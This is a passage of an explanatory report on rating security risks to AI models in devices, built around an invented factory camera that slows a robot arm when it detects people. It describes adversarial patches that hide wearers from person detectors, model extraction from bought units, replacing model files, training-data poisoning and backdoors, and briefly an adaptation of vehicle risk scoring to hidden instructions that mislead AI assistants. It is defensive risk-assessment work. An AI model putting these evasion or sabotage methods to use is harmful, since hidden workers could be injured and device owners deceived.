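The attacker has several advantages here over one who alters a traffic sign. He can point the umbrella at the drone, which largely solves the problem of viewing angle, and the umbrella covers him from above. Xie and colleagues note that printed sheets of paper are barely visible from the air, and that projected patterns need suitable light and a flat surface nearby. The drone's movement probably helps too, since the pattern grows in the image as the drone approaches, and the researchers optimised the pattern for these shrinking distances.

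Sound can have a similar effect. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that disturbs the motorised mount holding a drone's camera steady. In physical trials on a commercial drone whose software is not public, the attack made the tracker switch to another target in 79.1% of cases on average and disabled tracking in 95.5%. Some trials took place on a bench and others in flight, with the drone hovering about 5 metres away. The attack's remaining failures came from noise in the acoustic control, so they don't show that the tracker itself was robust.

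The experiments most relevant to the invented camera are those with patterns worn by people. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches while moving around normally, and the patches hid them from person detectors. The effect was stronger at 1 to 1.5 metres. A camera above a robot cell would usually be farther away and would see a jacket at a steep angle, so a pattern on a helmet might work better. But the camera does not move and the factory lighting hardly changes, so an attacker would face much less variation there than outdoors.

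### Which attackers have the access that research assumes?

A successful test shows what an attacker can do with a given level of access. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out how often outsiders have that access (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Only 4.1% described systems in which an outsider could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as the strongest evasion attacks require. 34.6% described systems that met the requirements for evasion without access to the model.

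The study also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need. The comparison covers 11 papers on evasion attacks without access to the model. Of the participants, 19.1% did not answer the question about query limits.

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of participants | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
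| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, although every type of attack they examined was possible somewhere in their sample. The mismatch is smaller than the third row suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on systems that allow more, which together make up at least 24.1% of the participants' systems.

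These figures are hard to apply to devices because the survey covered AI of every kind and recorded the access that practitioners knew about. A manufacturer that doesn't share its model weights could truthfully answer "no access" while selling thousands of units that contain them. For products on general sale, 4.1% is therefore more plausibly a lower limit than an estimate.

How much a buyer can learn from a device depends on the product, and researchers have made different assumptions about it. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no generally effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign recognition. A year later Xie and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, considered it feasible to buy a drone and reverse-engineer its tracking model. Both may be right, since a car costs more than a drone and its systems are harder to isolate.

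Making thousands of queries is also harder in a factory. The digit-recognition experiment in the previous section used about 6,000 queries to train a substitute model. A worker who walked past the hypothetical camera once a minute would need more than twelve eight-hour shifts to make that many, and somebody would probably notice. If he bought a used camera, he could run the queries at home.

### Why attackers may choose a simpler route

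Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom need the methods that researchers study, because simpler ones work. They examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of the company name or left it out, all of which can be done without computing a gradient.

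The researchers looked only at pages for which the detector gave a low-confidence result, so their analysts would never have seen pages whose adversarial images produced a high-confidence rating of harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell with certainty from a finished page how its author made it. The study establishes that simple tricks are common and often effective, but it provides weaker evidence of how rare sophisticated ones are.

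The paper's second example is a 2021 competition in which participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on day 42, having deliberately waited to see how others did. A single person took third place with 608 queries and finished on day 12. Research usually measures an attack's effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took less effort, although they finished much later. An assessment that counts only queries would miss the working time and expertise an attack requires.

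On this argument, the first risk to examine in the robot cell is that an employee could tape over the lens of the invented camera. The detector would probably find no person in the black image, and the arm would keep its speed. The employee could also turn the camera slightly to one side. Either would take a few seconds and no knowledge of AI, and would endanger everyone in the cell. A patterned jacket hides only its wearer from the detector, but it is harder to recognise as sabotage, which could make it attractive to someone who wants to avoid blame.

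The opposing view is that security tests should assume a capable attacker, because a system that is safe only while attackers remain ignorant may not stay safe. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that strong attackers may turn to AI models in future, but they object to threat models that ignore cost and the rest of the system. The disagreement matters less for devices than for services on a company's own servers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, describes gradient attacks as impractical because an outsider has neither the model nor a way to query it. But someone who has bought a camera can at least query its model, and may also have the model itself.

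### What happened at Verkada

The breach at the camera company Verkada is an example of the simpler route. The FTC, the US consumer protection authority, referred the case to the Department of Justice. The details below are allegations from the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024).

The complaint describes two intrusions. In December 2020 a Verkada employee failed to restore the security settings on an old server used to build firmware, the software that runs on devices. An intruder installed the malicious program Mirai there and used the server to attack other internet addresses. Verkada learned of this only when Amazon, its cloud provider, noticed the activity more than two weeks later. Because Verkada kept inadequate logs, investigators could not determine whether the intruder had also accessed or copied data. The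 complaint does not allege that anyone changed the firmware, but an intruder on a build server could plant a manipulated model that the maker would then distribute.

On 8 March 2021 another intruder exploited a flaw in the customer support server and obtained an account with administrator rights, which gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada's internal investigation found that the intruder had opened thousands of them, some for more than 90 minutes, and had copied several gigabytes of data. The intruder also used the company's AI-supported search for people in its recordings and ran commands on customers' cameras.

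Those commands are the most important detail for AI on devices because they amount to at least part of the software control in profile A2, where an attacker rarely needs an adversarial input. Through one server, the intruder could reach more cameras than with any printed pattern, without knowing anything about the models on them.

Verkada did not notice the breach until a news organisation asked it for comment. The intruder, whom SecurityWeek describes as a hacktivist, had told the press. Someone who wanted to stay undetected might have kept the access for much longer.

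### Few attacks, or few reports?

There are few known incidents in which someone maliciously misled a model with an adversarial input. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The search also does not cover attacks on devices released after August 2022.

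Some cases that the literature presents as real are weak evidence too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed examples mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would have had a reason to attack it.

Such attacks may be rare because they are difficult and attackers have easier options. The tests on cars, the phishing pages and Verkada support this explanation. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) also supports it. That survey also asked about incidents unknown to the media and concluded that they were less common than ordinary security incidents. The attacks on drones are the main evidence against this explanation, because they worked on several products.

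The other possibility is that victims rarely notice or report attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine-learning systems are considerably more frequent than many practitioners realise. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they thought they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged 50 on a scale from 1 to 100 but varied widely in both directions, and the researchers concluded that they contained too little information to analyse. Verkada missed two intrusions of a familiar kind, so there is little reason to expect a similar company to notice a few wrong answers from a model.

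The more plausible reading depends on whether the attack leaves a trace. If someone makes the hypothetical camera detect people who are not there, the arm keeps slowing and the factory will investigate, so a lack of complaints would be fairly good evidence that nobody is doing it. If a pattern hides a worker, the camera records an empty cell, as it would on a quiet day. The worker has no reason to report it, and the first sign may be an accident.

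The first reading allows an assessor to rate an elaborate attack as less likely if the attacker has an easier route to the same goal and the assessment also covers that route. Under the second, a lack of reports does not justify a lower rating, so the assessor has to base the rating on the access and effort the attack requires and on tests of the product itself. For the hidden worker, the manufacturer should follow the second reading, because a rating that is too low could lead to someone losing a hand, while one that is too high would mean spending some money on an unnecessary light barrier.

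## How is a threat turned into a risk rating?

The vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a procedure for rating threats called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Car makers use it because UN Regulation No. 155 makes a risk assessment a condition for approving a vehicle type. The standard does not cover factory cameras, but the manufacturer of the hypothetical camera can borrow the procedure and consider people in the robot cell instead of road users. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) note in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard specifies what analysts have to do but not how. The standard's point values and risk matrix are examples that a company may replace.

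### From assets to attack paths

The analyst first draws a boundary around the system, lists its interfaces and writes down assumptions, such as who can reach the camera. The analyst then lists the assets, meaning anything worth protecting, and the property to preserve for each (confidentiality, integrity or availability). One asset of the hypothetical camera is the "person present" message sent to the robot, for which integrity matters most.

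A damage scenario describes the harm, such as the arm hitting a worker at full speed. A threat scenario describes how an asset loses its security property and so causes that harm. Here, the camera reports that the cell is empty while somebody is in it. An attack path is the sequence of steps an attacker takes to make this happen. Breier and Hou want techniques such as fault injection to appear only in attack paths. An analyst who lists "fault injection" as a threat may rate the impact by how sophisticated the technique looks, and may overlook an easier way to get the same result.

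Attack trees help analysts find such alternatives. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes how the attacker's goal at the root branches into smaller steps. The attacker must complete every step at an AND branch but only one at an OR branch.

Marques and colleagues repeat the standard's example of a car's headlamps. An attacker takes over the navigation unit over Bluetooth and makes it send false signals. The gateway between the car's networks passes them on, and the headlamps go out while the car is driving at night. The damage scenario is a collision with a narrow object such as a tree. In another scenario, the attacker floods the network with messages and the headlamps stay on low beam, which is a nuisance.

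### Scoring feasibility and impact

The standard's most detailed method for rating an attack path gives points for five factors, as Breier and Hou set out.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
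| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; made to order: 7; several kinds made to order: 9 |

The points measure difficulty, so a lower sum means higher feasibility. A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.

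The steps between levels are uneven. An attack that takes four weeks scores 4 points for time, and one that takes five weeks scores 17. That 13-point gap is wider than the medium and low bands combined. An attack that takes up to six months scores only 10 points on the scale from EVITA, an older vehicle security project that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe.

Analysts then use a matrix to combine each impact rating with the feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The version that Marques and colleagues adapt from the standard looks like this:

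| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the headlamp example, the false signal has medium feasibility and severe impact, which gives a risk of 4. The flooding attack has low feasibility and moderate impact, which gives 2. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the rating is usually based on the most feasible one. The last step, risk treatment, is to decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

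Marques and colleagues also rated the false signal by their own method, which takes likelihood and required skill from a public catalogue of attack patterns. The result was 3 instead of 4. A one-step difference between two reasonable methods can matter when a company sets a threshold for action.

### Three threats to the invented camera

Suppose the robot arm is heavy enough to kill someone it hits at full speed, so the safety impact of hiding a person is "severe". If the arm could at worst crush a hand, the manufacturer might choose "major", and every safety risk value below would fall by one.

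A worker who knows machine learning could use public person detectors to design a pattern, print it on a jacket and test it during his shifts. He sees only whether the arm slows, so he will probably need more than a month. The attack requires an expert but no confidential information, and the equipment is standard (a computer and a printer). He is in the cell every day but has to avoid attention, so the window of opportunity is rated "easy".

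The attacker could also buy a used camera, copy its model and optimise the pattern on the copy. If he uses fault injection to get past the lock on the camera's memory, he needs specialised equipment. Copying the model and optimising the pattern each take a few weeks, and together they take more than a month. He has unlimited time with the camera he bought, but somebody still has to wear the pattern in the factory.

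An intruder in the factory network could instead overwrite the model file with one that never detects anybody, assuming the camera checks the signature of its program but not that of the model file. The intruder needs up to a month to find a flaw that gives control of the camera, and the factory's firewall makes the window of opportunity moderate.

| | Pattern made without the model | Pattern made from a copied model | Replaced model file |
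|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 24 | 28 | 14 |
| Feasibility | Low | Very low | Medium |
| Impact | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Risk value | 3 | 2 | 4 |

These ratings depend heavily on the estimates. If the worker finished his pattern within a month, the sum would fall from 24 to 11 and the risk would rise from 3 to 5. EVITA assigns 10 points for up to six months, which would make the sum 17 and the risk 4. Replacing the model file is one point short of high feasibility. A manufacturer should therefore record the reason for each number, because a reviewer cannot judge a sum of 24 without knowing how long the assessor expected the work to take.

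Copying the model also harms the manufacturer, because a competitor might use it. The standard lets a company add impact categories for its own assets. An attacker can steal the model without visiting the factory, so only the extraction is scored, with 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 14 makes feasibility medium, and with a major financial impact, the risk is 3.

In the table, the attack appears less dangerous when the attacker buys a camera, because the rules count the camera only as extra equipment. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it causes at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. An analyst who records the damage only as "a worker is hidden in one factory" would find that the pattern made without the model dominates the one made from a copy of it, and could drop the second path. But a pattern tested on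 the exact model is more likely to work and can work in every factory that uses the camera, so the damage scenario should mention the whole fleet of cameras.

Taping over the lens achieves the same result more easily than either pattern. It scores 1 point, for the window of opportunity, so its risk rating is 5. Breier and Hou would have the manufacturer address the tape attack first and then rate the patterns again, because the patterns may then be the easiest remaining attacks.

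### Developing an attack and repeating it

The ratings so far assume that the attacker is the first person to carry out each attack. The certification rules for smart cards rate the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of using it on another card. Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

The distinction raises all three risk ratings for the camera, and the lowest rises most. Once somebody has posted a working pattern online, a layman can print it the same evening. His score is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, whichever way the pattern was made. The risk rises from 3 to 5 if the pattern's designer had no copy of the model, and from 2 to 5 if he had one. For the model file, a published tool might reduce the time needed to a day and the expertise needed to proficient. The sum would then be 0 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7, and the risk would rise from 4 to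 5.

Breier and Hou would base the rating on the person who repeats the attack, unless evidence shows that the preparation has to start again for each unit, because vehicles stay in use for well over a decade and procedures and extracted secrets can spread in that time. The same reasoning applies to 5,000 cameras that share one model. If each camera had a different version of the model, an attacker would have to repeat part of the preparation, and the score for repeating the attack should rise accordingly.

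A reasonable objection is that nobody may ever develop or publish such a pattern, and that a list on which everything scores 5 does not tell the manufacturer where to begin. The manufacturer can keep both ratings, using the one for repeating an attack to decide which attacks need treatment and the one for developing it to help put them in order. The unprotected model file would come before the patterns, since it takes the least effort to exploit for the first time.

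### How the scales rate physical attacks

The standard offers two quicker ways to rate feasibility. One looks only at the attack vector, that is, how close the attacker has to come. An attack over a network is high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. The other uses the exploitability part of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System:

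E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to take part. A higher E means an easier attack, and an E of up to 1.05 counts as very low.

Breier and Hou show that physical attacks always fall in this lowest band. Physical access gives V a value of 0.20, and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so E is at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91. For a network attack, E can reach 3.89. The 0.91 limit applies both to an open debug port and to a key inside a tested security chip.

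These scales give plainly wrong ratings for the camera. Taping over the lens means touching the device, so the attack counts as physical and its feasibility as very low. The risk would be 2, even though anyone in the cell can do it in seconds. A worn pattern fits none of the categories, because the wearer neither touches the camera nor sends anything through a network. Quick ratings may be good enough for sorting network flaws, but they are unsuitable for a device that attackers can hold or stand in front of.

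The point method has the opposite weakness. Breier and Hou rated an electromagnetic disturbance that makes a chip accept unapproved software. The points added up to 27 for the first attacker to carry it out, 21 for a stranger who has to remove and return the part unnoticed, 15 for a workshop, and 11 for an owner who repeats a published attack. The same vulnerability in the same chip therefore received all four feasibility ratings.

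They trace this to the lack of a rule about proof. Rating a hardware attack as very difficult is a claim that the chip resists it. They ask for a recorded argument, an evaluation report or a test on production hardware to support that claim, depending on the impact and on how far the attack reaches beyond one unit. Until that evidence exists, the chip's claimed resistance does not count toward the rating. The hypothetical camera would need a test, because the impact is severe and all units share the model. Until that test is done, copying the model would score 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 8 means high feasibility, which raises the financial risk from 3 to 4.

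Breier and Hou checked their rules against ten published attacks on car components. All ten needed physical access, so both quick methods would have rated them very low. If each attack had at least major impact, the new rules would have required test evidence for eight and documents for two. The sample contains only successful attacks, so it cannot show whether the rules would also require costly tests of hardware that would have resisted attack. Breier and Hou also have not measured whether different analysts would reach the same ratings.

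### Where the method strains for AI

The five factors measure the effort an attack takes but not its probability of success. This matters for an adversarial pattern because, unlike an open debug port, it works only some of the time. In the traffic-sign tests by Wang and colleagues, the same stickers fooled one car and left three unaffected.

A low success rate does little to reduce the risk if an attacker can easily keep trying. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer for a complete walk through the cell only once in 20 attempts. If the wearer makes 20 walks a day and the attempts are independent, the arm would fail to slow at least once on 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of days. The failed attempts would attract no attention because the arm slows as it should. The assessor can account for this by defining success as the arm failing to slow at least once in a day, and then estimating how much work it takes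 to make a pattern that achieves this.

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to measure the effort needed to attack models in autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value can represent this effort and instead use four values, which analysts have to interpret separately. *FRAME* (2025) describes an automated assessment for system owners without expertise in adversarial machine learning.

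Some analysts change the factors themselves. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) adapts the vehicle standard to attacks in which hidden instructions mislead an AI assistant. Its scale for the window of opportunity runs from any time to about once a year. It also rates how much the victim has to do, and an attack that requires no action counts as the easiest. This factor would be useful for a device with a language model but would make no difference to the camera, which watches whoever walks past.

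TARA also assumes that a company can reduce a risk after finding it. With ordinary software, the manufacturer can often fix the faulty code and lower the rating. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, argue that AI models are inherently vulnerable to misleading inputs, and that many defences stop particular attacks without solving the general problem. An update that defeats one pattern on the camera therefore doesn't show that evasion is solved. The updated model needs its own tests, and the risk may stay high unless something other than the model slows the arm.

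Ratings also go out of date, even when the device doesn't change. Elapsed time and expertise depend on what experts know on the day of the assessment, so a single publication or a better tool can lower both. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list freely available attack libraries, the largest of which contained 41 evasion attacks at the end of 2023. If such a tool let a layman design the camera pattern without a copy of the model, the sum would fall from 24 to 18 and the risk would rise from 3 to 4. If it also shortened the work to under a month, the sum would fall to 5 and the risk would rise to 5.

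The manufacturer therefore needs to date the assessment and list the events that would reopen it, such as a published attack on the same chip or a new model version. Unger and colleagues observe that companies mostly manage risks in large tables, which are laborious to update and hide the connections between entries. For example, if the same estimate of the attacker's expertise appears in 40 rows, anyone revising it has to find and change every row.

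### Assessments of self-driving cars

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies TARA to the camera-based perception of self-driving cars. It combines TARA with the car industry's hazard analysis, which covers accidental failures. One threat in the paper is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. The paper rates the impact as high because the sticker could cause a crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close. The resulting risk is high.

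They gave training data poisoning a high feasibility rating, calling it easy. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe it as comparatively complex and knew of no incident involving vehicles, although they consider backdoors easier to plant for someone who controls part of the data. The disagreement is hard to settle in general because the feasibility of poisoning depends on where a company gets its images. A manufacturer that photographs its own staff in a locked hall faces a different risk from one that downloads pictures from the internet.

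Kathrin Grosse and Alexandre Alahi also assessed AI attacks on autonomous vehicles qualitatively. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, they compared attacks on different driving tasks by exposure and severity but did not carry out a complete TARA. Both researchers also contributed to the 2024 paper by Fernández Llorca and colleagues, which sorts threats by how concretely someone has demonstrated them:

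| Level | What someone has demonstrated |
|---|---|
| I | The weakness exists in a type of model used in vehicles, but on an unrelated task |
| II | It exists on a relevant task, such as recognising traffic signs |
| III | It also appears in a vehicle or a similar test system |
| IV | It has affected a vehicle on the road |

Most of the attacks they list are at level II. Altered traffic signs reach level III, as does a backdoor that disturbed lane detection in a small test vehicle. The incidents they found on real roads were probably accidents, not attacks. The levels describe the evidence and do not predict the order of events, since a weakness can appear on the road before anyone studies it in a laboratory. For the invented camera, published experiments with patterns on clothing would support level II. The manufacturer would have to test the patterns on its own product to learn whether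 they reach level III.

Chakraborty and Chen (2024) ranked physical attacks on vehicle perception in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*. They collected attacks from 56 papers published between 2017 and 2023, sorted them into eight types and scored them on seven measures, taking into account factors such as cost, concealment and ease of use. Printed images of objects such as pedestrians, printed patches, and camouflage that covers a whole object ranked highest. They note that laser attacks often succeed but are unlikely in daily life, because the equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street.

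Chakraborty and Chen define risk as the likelihood that someone will use an attack, so their ranking leaves out how much harm the attack does. In TARA's terms, the ranking is closer to feasibility than to risk. It still supports prioritizing printed patterns over lasers when the manufacturer tests the camera. In a factory, a laser would be even less attractive to an attacker, because colleagues would see the equipment.

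### Testing automated TARA

A vehicle can have hundreds of threat scenarios, so companies want to automate part of the analysis. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DefenseWeaver, a tool that breaks a detailed description of a vehicle's components into small parts and has a language model propose attacks on each. Other instances of the model join these attacks into attack trees and rate them.

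The researchers used the tool in four real vehicle projects and confirmed 11 of its attack paths in practice. Two of the cars had the same chain of components from the entertainment system to the door controls. The tool found an outdated encryption library in one and an exposed debug connection in the other, and rated their risks 3 and 4. A general threat list would probably have treated the two cars alike.

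Yang and colleagues also compared the tool with seven human experts on six systems, including a drone and a ship's navigation system. The tool's attack trees scored 105% higher than the experts' for novelty and about 44% higher for how well they matched the system, but only about 6% higher for logic. The tool took less than half a minute per case. The experts who drew the human trees also judged the results, though none scored their own. The comparison did not test the accuracy of the feasibility points. The 11 confirmed paths show that the tool can find real attacks, but not how many it missed, because the researchers considered testing only paths that the tool had rated medium or higher.

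The tool can also distort the rating when it combines the steps of a path. For steps in sequence, it takes the highest score on each factor. This makes sense for expertise, since one expert can carry out several steps, but durations add up. For the pattern made from a copied model, extraction and design each take less than a month and score 4 for time. Under the tool's rule, the time score would stay at 4, giving a sum of 15, medium feasibility and a risk of 4. Adding the durations raises the time score to 17 and the sum to 28, which lowers the risk to 2.

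In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested where automation stops working. They gave eight language models a database of 12,786 known software flaws and 140 security incidents, and asked them to reconstruct four real attacks on cars. To stop the models from recalling the answers, they removed the incident being reconstructed and hid the vehicle names. In 320 trials, the models could produce the general course of an attack, but the technical details still required a human expert. DefenseWeaver seems to have done better on details, probably because the manufacturers had supplied exact software versions and interfaces. *GARAGE* used models from around the end of 2025, so the limit may have changed since.

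The camera's manufacturer would find such a tool most useful for identifying attack paths that its own staff have overlooked. The tool could not determine from a diagram whether the memory lock on this chip would take a day or six months to break, and that difference alone is worth 17 points.

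## Can the risk to a model be calculated from published attack results?

The points in TARA measure how much work an attack takes but not how often it succeeds. Researchers have published success rates for many attacks on AI models. *FRAME*, by Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University, combines these rates with information from a system's developers to calculate a risk score from 0 to 10 for each attack. Developers without training in adversarial machine learning could then rank the threats to their own product, if the published rates apply to it.

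### From a questionnaire to a likelihood

The method begins with 33 questions. Four are about the system, such as what type of model it uses and what data it processes. Eighteen are about the conditions for an attack, such as how easily an attacker can change the training data or put a manipulated object in front of a sensor. The other eleven are about how severe different harms would be, from a wrong output for one chosen input to the reconstruction of training data. Developers answer for one kind of attacker at a time, because an employee and a customer have different access. A language model rewords the questions to suit the product, and the software converts the answers about conditions and harm into numbers between 0 and 1.

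A fixed map links about 80 variants of attack to the conditions they need and the harm they cause. Evasion with a substitute model, for instance, depends partly on how easily the attacker can find similar training data and how much he knows about the model's design. The feasibility of an attack is the product of the scores for its conditions:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Because the condition scores are multiplied, a single score near zero makes the whole attack rate as nearly infeasible, whereas in TARA easy factors can partly offset a hard one. Multiplication also lowers the score of attacks with many conditions. Five conditions that each score 0.8 give 0.33, less than a single condition that scores 0.4.

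The software calculates feasibility separately for digital attacks, such as a manipulated image file sent through an interface, and for physical ones, such as a printed pattern. It takes the logarithm of each value and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the system gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

The success rates come from a database of published attacks. If the database has records that match both the attack and the system, the software uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and calculates a weighted average:

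R = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

B is the average success rate of the records found at each step, and w is a weight that is larger for closer matches. In an invented example, attacks on similar person detectors succeed 50% of the time (weight 0.6), attacks on other object detectors 70% (weight 0.3) and attacks on any image model 90% (weight 0.1), so the estimate is 60%.

The likelihood of an attack combines its digital and physical versions:

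L = 1 − (1 − F_digital × R_digital) × (1 − F_physical × R_physical)

In an invented example, the digital version of an attack has a feasibility of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.9, and the physical version has a feasibility of 0.7 and a success rate of 0.4. Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives 0.18 for the digital version and 0.28 for the physical version, so the likelihood is 1 − 0.82 × 0.72 = 0.41. The formula treats the two versions as independent attempts, but in practice they may fail for the same reason, such as the model's general resistance to this type of attack.

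### A probable misprint in the impact formula

The risk score is ten times the likelihood times the impact, with a maximum of 10. *FRAME* gives this formula for the impact, where each i is the severity of one kind of harm:

I = (1 − i₁) × (1 − i₂) × …

If the invented attack causes two kinds of harm with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the impact is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the risk is 0.41 out of 10. Under this formula, more severe harm lowers the risk. But the paper's next sentence describes an impact that rises with the number and severity of the harms. The complement, 1 − (1 − i₁) × (1 − i₂), fits that description and gives an impact of 0.9 and a risk of 3.69.

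The appendices of the August 2025 version of *FRAME* contain no correction, but the paper's results suggest that the researchers calculated with the complement. In their test on an email filter, an evasion attack scored 7.48. The map assigns evasion only one kind of harm, so under the printed formula its severity could have been at most 0.25. The filter's developers considered the same attack one of the most serious. The mistake is therefore probably in the text, not the software, but anyone who programmed the method from the paper would get a badly distorted ranking.

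### How good are the success rates?

To build the database, the researchers searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2010 and kept those from selected conferences and journals. They used ChatGPT-4o to extract the type of attack, the target and the success rate from each paper, and a second prompt to check unclear entries. They examined 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8, which could mean that most records contain a small mistake or that a fifth of them are useless. A wrong success rate changes the risk directly, unlike a wrong publication year.

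Even a correctly extracted success rate may be too high. Researchers have little reason to write about failed attacks, and leading conferences have little reason to accept such papers, so the database probably overstates how often attacks succeed. When Wang and colleagues tested traffic-sign attacks, for example, the rate fell from 51.6% in the original papers to 6.67% on commercial cars. With a feasibility of 0.7 and the highest severity, the risk is 3.6 at the first rate and 0.5 at the second.

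The records are also unevenly distributed. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers. More than 80% of the records concern attacks that make a model give wrong answers, and only 4% concern attacks on availability, such as inputs that make it slow. A camera maker would find plenty of material on evasion, but the maker of a battery-powered sensor would find much less on how often attackers manage to drain the battery, and the software would have to rely on records that only loosely match its case.

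### What the experts confirmed

The researchers tried the method on six systems in use: a model that scores customer reviews, an email filter, a model that distributes traffic in a mobile network, one that ranks product photos, one that directs a satellite's radio beams and one that judges how well products match a search. Developers of each system filled in the questionnaire and reviewed the resulting list, and in all six cases they agreed with it. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed the same lists and completed one joint evaluation. They rated the overall accuracy at 8 to 10 out of 10 for each system, with an average of 9.

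These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experts saw the software's list before judging it, and a plausible list is easy to approve. The experts also agreed on their ratings as a group, so the study has one expert opinion per system instead of three. The developers' approval is partly circular, because the ranking depends on their own answers about which harm would be most severe. In a stricter test, the experts would rank the attacks before seeing the software's list, or compare it with a second list in a different order without knowing which one the software produced.

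The scores also give reason to doubt how closely the method fits each system. Evasion by trial and error, in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions, scored 7.48 for both the email filter and the photo ranking. It scored 5.984, exactly four-fifths as much, for both the review scoring and the product search. The simplest explanation is that the software calculated the same likelihood, 0.748, for all four systems, and the scores differed only because of the developers' answers about severity. If so, the likelihood did not depend on whether the attacker manipulated an email, a photo or a review. The researchers kept the questionnaire answers confidential, so readers cannot check this.

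Rescaling may be part of the reason. The most feasible attack on each system gets a feasibility of 1, however difficult it is. Suppose the original values for one product range from 0.001 to 0.5, and an attack with a value of 0.1 is rescaled to 0.74. If the manufacturer makes every attack ten times less feasible, that attack still gets 0.74. The scores can therefore rank the attacks on one product, but they are unsuitable for comparing two products or for a rule such as "treat every risk above 5". *FRAME* proposes combining the lists for all the models in a system into one, and the combined list would have the same problem.

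### Does retraining reduce the score correctly?

The researchers also show how the method could account for a precaution, using adversarial training on misleading inputs as an example. They multiply the original risk by the attack's published success rate after such training. In the review-scoring system, that rate was 30%, so the risk of evasion by trial and error fell from 5.984 to 1.795. One chart pairs the original scores with the wrong attacks, but the text and the later chart agree on these values.

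This calculation counts the success rate twice, because the original score already contains one. If an attack succeeded 40% of the time both before and after the training, the formula would reduce the risk by 60% even though the training had achieved nothing. Replacing the old rate with the new one would avoid the error.

The new rate also has to be measured against a comparable attacker. Zhang and colleagues found adversarial training useless against an attacker with an identical copy of the model, so the maker of the hypothetical camera could not use a rate of 30% for an attacker who has extracted the model from a used unit.

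### Devices that an attacker can buy

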